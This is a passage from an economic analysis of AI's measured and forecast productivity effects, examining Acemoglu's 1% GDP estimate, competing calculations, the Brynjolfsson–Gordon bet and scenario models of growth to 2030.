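The business cycle also distorts the figures. When demand recovers, companies often work their existing staff and machines harder before they hire. One remedy is to average over a whole cycle. In early 2026 the bureau estimated that productivity had grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with about 1.5% a year in the previous cycle. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a measure of TFP that adjusts for how hard companies are using their workers and machines. It infers this partly from changes in hours per worker. If a factory adds a night shift, for example, the adjustment is meant to keep the extra output from being counted as better technology. A real AI take-off should eventually raise this measure too.

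Comparing industries is a more direct test, because if AI is raising productivity, the industries most exposed to it should show faster growth than the rest. Soto and colleagues compared highly exposed industries, such as finance and professional services, with less exposed ones, such as construction and hospitality. Productivity seemed to grow faster in the exposed industries, but the trends in every group had been fairly steady over time. This suggests that the gains researchers find in experiments on individual tasks were not yet adding up across whole industries.

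The best evidence for an AI effect comes from the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reported that output per worker there rose by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy and the sector's own average of 7.7% a year since 2010.

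However, this sector sells AI computing as well as using AI. In the invented example, the cloud company's two new workers each produce $500,000, so the information sector looks much more productive even though the two companies' combined productivity has fallen. Data centres may be inflating the sector's real figures in the same way. The sector also employs only 1.8% of workers, so its success is weak evidence of how AI affects most jobs.

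### Small, late or unmeasured?

The lack of a clear AI effect fits three explanations. AI's effects may be small, as DeLong's comparison with the spreadsheet implies. They may be delayed because companies have not yet reorganised. Or they may already be large, but in forms that GDP doesn't count.

*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of executives, found that AI use at typical American firms was widespread but shallow. Executives reported productivity gains and expected larger ones, but the gains they perceived exceeded what the researchers could measure. The executives may have been too optimistic, counted projects that had yet to produce results, or noticed real improvements that do not show up in revenue. These explanations are hard to tell apart. The gains seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and improvements in products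 are harder to measure than cuts in payroll.

Brynjolfsson's explanation combines delay with mismeasurement. Suppose a company of 100 people has five of them spend a year redesigning its work around AI. Their hours count as labour, but the redesign does not count as output, so measured productivity falls by 5%. When the redesign starts to raise output, measured productivity rises faster than it should, because the statistics left out the investment behind it. Brynjolfsson calls this dip and recovery the "productivity J-curve", and he read the 2025 figures as the start of the recovery.

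Better evidence could separate the three explanations. If the gains are late, the gap between exposed and unexposed industries should widen over the next few years. If they are unmeasured, people should demand more and more money to give up AI services, even while official productivity stays flat. If AI's effects are small, neither should happen. In November 2026, the Federal Reserve's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, gave no date for when the gains would arrive, although he thought AI construction was already adding to inflation (Schneider 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*).

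### The bet between Brynjolfsson and Gordon

Brynjolfsson has publicly bet Robert Gordon, who is more pessimistic, that labour productivity in American nonfarm business will grow by more than 1.8% a year on average between the first quarter of 2020 and the last quarter of 2029.

Brynjolfsson is ahead. If productivity grew by 2.2% a year up to the end of 2025, it needs to grow by only about 1.2% a year over the remaining four years for him to win. It grew by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

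The bet will settle whether productivity growth in the 2020s was as weak as Gordon expected, but not whether AI explains the result. Much of Brynjolfsson's lead comes from growth that Carollo and colleagues think had little to do with generative AI. Gordon could win despite a boost from AI if growth from other sources slowed enough. Neither result would test DeLong's claim about consumer surplus, because productivity figures leave that surplus out. His GDP forecast could also be right if either side won narrowly, because an extra 0.1 percentage points a year would make little difference to the average.

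## How sound is the 1% estimate that DeLong takes from Acemoglu?

The only number in DeLong's growth forecast is a GDP gain of perhaps 1% over a decade, which he took from Acemoglu in June 2025. DeLong called this Acemoglu's "central estimate" and added that about 5% of tasks in the economy were profitable to automate.

The 1% estimate comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), an article in *Economic Policy* that Acemoglu circulated under the same title as a working paper in 2024. Both versions put the gain in total factor productivity at no more than 0.66% over ten years, or 0.53% after adjusting for tasks that are hard for AI to learn. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* gives 0.71%, which is in neither abstract.

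### How Acemoglu gets to 1%

Acemoglu treats the economy as a large collection of tasks and uses Hulten's theorem to add up what AI saves on each. Under the theorem, a small efficiency gain in one activity raises economy-wide TFP by that gain times the activity's share of the economy. If bookkeeping makes up 2% of GDP and software makes it 10% cheaper, TFP rises by 0.2%.

The theorem ignores knock-on effects, such as bookkeepers moving to other jobs. In a competitive economy this causes little error, because a worker or machine already adds about as much value in one use as in another, so moving a few of them hardly changes total output. The approximation gets worse as the changes get larger.

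Acemoglu therefore needs the share of the economy that AI affects and the average saving within that share. To estimate the share, he began with work by Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4 rate about 19,000 tasks by how much of each task AI could do. He counted a task as exposed only if AI could do more than half of it, and weighted occupations by their total wages. Exposed tasks made up 20% of the economy.

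But a task that AI can do may still be cheaper to leave to a person. Svanberg and colleagues estimated that 23% of the tasks exposed to computer vision (software that interprets images) would be profitable to automate within ten years. Acemoglu applied this figure to all exposed tasks, which gave him 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of the economy.

He took the saving from two experiments. Noy and Zhang found that office workers with ChatGPT finished short writing tasks 40% faster. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that customer-service staff with an AI assistant solved problems 14% faster. Acemoglu treated the average, 27%, as a saving in labour costs. Since labour makes up 53.5% of the cost of exposed work, the total cost falls by 0.27 × 0.535 = 14.4%. The result is:

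TFP gain over ten years = 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66%

Acemoglu thinks this is too high, because both experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Such tasks have a reliable measure of success and a simple link between what the worker does and whether it succeeds. Diagnosing a persistent cough has neither, and there is often no record of the right answer, so a model can only copy what doctors usually do. Acemoglu classified about 73% of the exposed work as easy. He had no data for the rest and assumed a labour saving of 7%, half of what the customer-service experiment found. This lowers the TFP gain to 0.53%.

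GDP rises by more than TFP because higher productivity makes it worthwhile to invest in more capital. If capital grows in step with output, the GDP gain is the TFP gain divided by one minus capital's share of income, which Acemoglu puts at 43%. Dividing by 0.57 turns TFP gains of 0.53% and 0.66% into GDP gains of 0.93% and 1.16%. He also estimates a GDP gain of about 1.4% to 1.56% if AI makes production more capital-intensive. That extra GDP would not make people better off, because they would have to consume less to pay for the investment.

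### Did DeLong report the estimate correctly?

DeLong's 1% is a fair rounding of the GDP figures, and he was right not to call it total factor productivity. But Acemoglu presents his numbers as upper limits under his assumptions, not as a central estimate.

DeLong also wrote that 5% of tasks were "currently" profitable to automate with existing systems, but Acemoglu's 4.6% is a forecast of the share that will be profitable to automate within ten years. The ratings Acemoglu used also include tasks that AI could do only with new software built around the models. His estimate therefore allows for some progress, even though DeLong applied it to "current-generation AI".

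DeLong said a 1% boost was roughly equal to everything the internet contributed in its first decade, but gave no source. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* also compares a 1.6% gain in GDP to the internet's impact without a measurement. A rough check suggests that DeLong's figure for the internet is too low. American output per hour grew about 1.5 percentage points a year faster from 1995 to 2004 than from the early 1970s to 1995, which left it roughly 14% higher than it would have been at the old pace. If the internet caused even a tenth of that gain, it added about 1.4%.

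### How the same formula gives 7%

The French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different inputs into Acemoglu's formula and got a gain ten times as large. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two calculations. The last column of the table below shows how Acemoglu's 0.66% changes when one of his inputs is replaced with Aghion and Bunel's and the others stay the same.

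| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's TFP gain with this one change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share of exposed tasks profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |
| **TFP gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** | |

No single input differs by more than a factor of three, but the differences multiply. Agreeing on the formula therefore settles very little.

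The 23% looks like the weakest of Acemoglu's inputs. He admitted that applying a figure for computer vision to all of AI was "not an innocuous step", but said he had no other source. A vision system may need cameras and custom training for each workplace, whereas millions of people can use the same chatbot, so the profitable share could easily be higher for language models.

Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, gave a much larger estimate at Harvard in September 2026. According to a Chinese report on the event, *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”* (Zhao, 2026), he said that current models, used as people now use them, could add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. Over ten years, that would make output per hour almost 20% higher. He based the estimate on how long users' tasks take on Anthropic's platform, and it depends on the gains spreading through the whole economy over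 the decade.

Anthropic sells AI, so it benefits when companies expect large gains. People also tend to bring a chatbot the tasks it does well, so its users' time savings are a poor guide to everyone else's. McCrory himself has used lower figures elsewhere. Estimates from conversations with Anthropic's model, Claude, imply that AI makes people about five times as productive at a task, but the scenarios he wrote with Korinek and colleagues start with a gain of only 35% to 57%, based on field trials and leading firms.

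### What Acemoglu leaves out

Acemoglu counts only savings on work that people already do. He leaves out improvements to previously automated tasks, because generative AI mostly affects different tasks. He also leaves out faster scientific research, which he thought unlikely to have large effects within ten years.

Acemoglu's most important omission is new products and new kinds of work. He accepts that these could matter more than all the cost savings, but he did not think AI research was aiming at them. He also warned that some new products would be harmful. In an experiment he cites, students would pay an average of $53 a month to keep using TikTok or Instagram while others did, but would also pay $19 to have everyone in their network leave, themselves included. The companies' revenue counts towards GDP even if users would rather the product did not exist. In a calculation he calls very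 speculative, AI used for manipulation and cyberattacks raises GDP by 2% while making people worse off by the equivalent of 0.72% of their consumption.

Other omissions would lower the estimate. Fewer than 1.5% of American businesses had invested in AI in 2019, and small firms may be slow to follow. Reorganisation is also expensive. Acemoglu cites research suggesting that the flat early part of the productivity J-curve could last 20 years for digital technologies. This is why he considered even 0.66% an upper limit.

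Acemoglu had barely changed his figures by June 2026. In an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, he expected gains of about 0.55% in TFP and 1% to 1.5% in GDP. He said huge gains from automation would need "something close to AGI", or artificial general intelligence, which could do essentially everything people can. He doubted that this was near, since current models still failed where work depends most on judgement. He again argued that new tasks were a better route to growth, citing podcasts, which greatly expanded the demand for news.

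In October 2026, Acemoglu wrote on Twitter that current models had "impressive capabilities" and that AI was potentially transformative. The economist Joshua Gans (2026) collected these posts and his own replies in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*. In an article that Gans quotes, Acemoglu suspects that AI companies are building a "distorted intelligence" that will malfunction more as people demand more of it. If he is right, AI would be too unreliable for many of the tasks that a higher estimate would have to include.

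### Why the estimate needs new inputs

Acemoglu's estimates of savings come from technology that was already old when DeLong endorsed the 1% estimate. The writers in the experiment used ChatGPT-3.5. In a third experiment, which Acemoglu used only as a check, programmers finished a task 55.8% faster with an assistant based on GPT-3. Acemoglu explained that the assistant wrote routine code, while people still had to plan the program, put it together and fix it. AI agents now do much of that work too. McCrory said the range of tasks models can complete on their own doubles roughly every four to seven months.

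Progress in mathematics has been even more striking. Moll and Imas cite OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as evidence that an explosion in capabilities is under way. This counts against DeLong's view that language models are comparable to the spreadsheet, but less against Acemoglu. Proofs can be checked and programs can be tested, so both have the clear measure of success that makes a task easy to learn in Acemoglu's sense, however hard it is for people. The advances are a strong reason to raise the estimated savings on such tasks, but a weaker reason to raise them for work like diagnosing the cough.

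More recent inputs also suggest that AI is ahead of Acemoglu's schedule. Korinek and colleagues estimate that by mid-2026 AI affected about 14% of the economy's tasks, and assume that people used it for 10% of the work on them. With labour's share at 60% and their starting gains per task, the formula gives:

TFP gain by mid-2026 = 0.60 × 0.14 × 0.10 × (0.30 to 0.45) = about 0.25% to 0.4%

(The last term is the gain per task in logarithms, where 0.30 equals a 35% gain.) That is already roughly 40% to 60% of what Acemoglu expected over ten years. It rests on assumptions and data about Claude, not on measured productivity. But if it is roughly right, AI use would have to stop growing soon for Acemoglu's limit to hold.

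The estimate leaves out faster research, but this seems to matter less over this period than the breakthroughs in mathematics suggest. In Korinek and colleagues' model, AI's effect on research adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, even with extreme progress. Laboratory work and other physical tasks still hold research back, and new ideas take years to accumulate. Korinek and colleagues consider this a lower bound, because they leave out some ways better research could speed up automation.

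### Is explosive growth the alternative?

One can reject the 1% estimate without expecting growth of 10% to 30% a year, mainly because of what Charles Jones calls "weak links", tasks that limit the whole process however fast the others become. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones points out that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. A computer can do a calculation instantly, but someone still has to decide which calculation is worth doing. Conversable Economist describes his other example, the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was lost in 1986 because a rubber seal failed.

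Suppose a report takes ten hours to produce and AI does three hours of the work instantly. The other seven hours remain, so output per hour rises by 43%, and improving how AI does its share can't raise it further. If AI does five of the ten hours, output per hour doubles, and if it does nine, output per hour rises tenfold. Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks, which are likely to be the hardest.

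Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, built this idea into a model of the American economy. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If AI instead makes the whole economy advance like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. The results are preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT to identify which tasks were automated in the past, which they call a "heroic measurement".

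Other forecasters expect weak links to matter much less. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, because its author expects automation to happen earlier. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a model in which growth may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks.

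The speed of automation accounts for much of this disagreement. In the report's example, automating 30% of the work raises output by 43% once. If the whole economy made that change in two years, it would grow by about 20% a year and then slow down. Over twenty years, the same change would add about 1.8% a year. Weak links limit how far output can rise before the remaining tasks are automated, but they do not rule out a short burst of very fast growth.

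Moll and Imas expect the change to be slow. They consider growth of 4% to 5% a year a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, although they do not call it a forecast. Double-digit growth, they argue, would need all of the following:

1. AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI makes cheap.
3. Customers can afford the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
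4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research and makes technology itself advance explosively.

Moll and Imas have bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. But even their baseline is growth of 4% to 5% a year. If the economy would otherwise grow by 2% a year, that would make GDP 21% to 34% higher after ten years, compared with 1% in DeLong's forecast.

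Korinek, Jones and their colleagues use scenarios to show what would have to happen for each kind of outcome. All the figures are for the start of 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of the work on those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people or firms use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
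| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| TFP compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate, except that the TFP gain he spread over ten years arrives by 2030. The substantial scenario does not require anything like AGI. In that scenario, AI could do about half of all knowledge work, but people would still do most of it without AI. Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably require AI systems that improve themselves.

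The authors attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Some economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme scenario was better treated as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects that were already visible. The model also leaves out advances in robotics, which could allow AI to do physical work. The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so the productivity figures published so far cannot show which one the economy is following.
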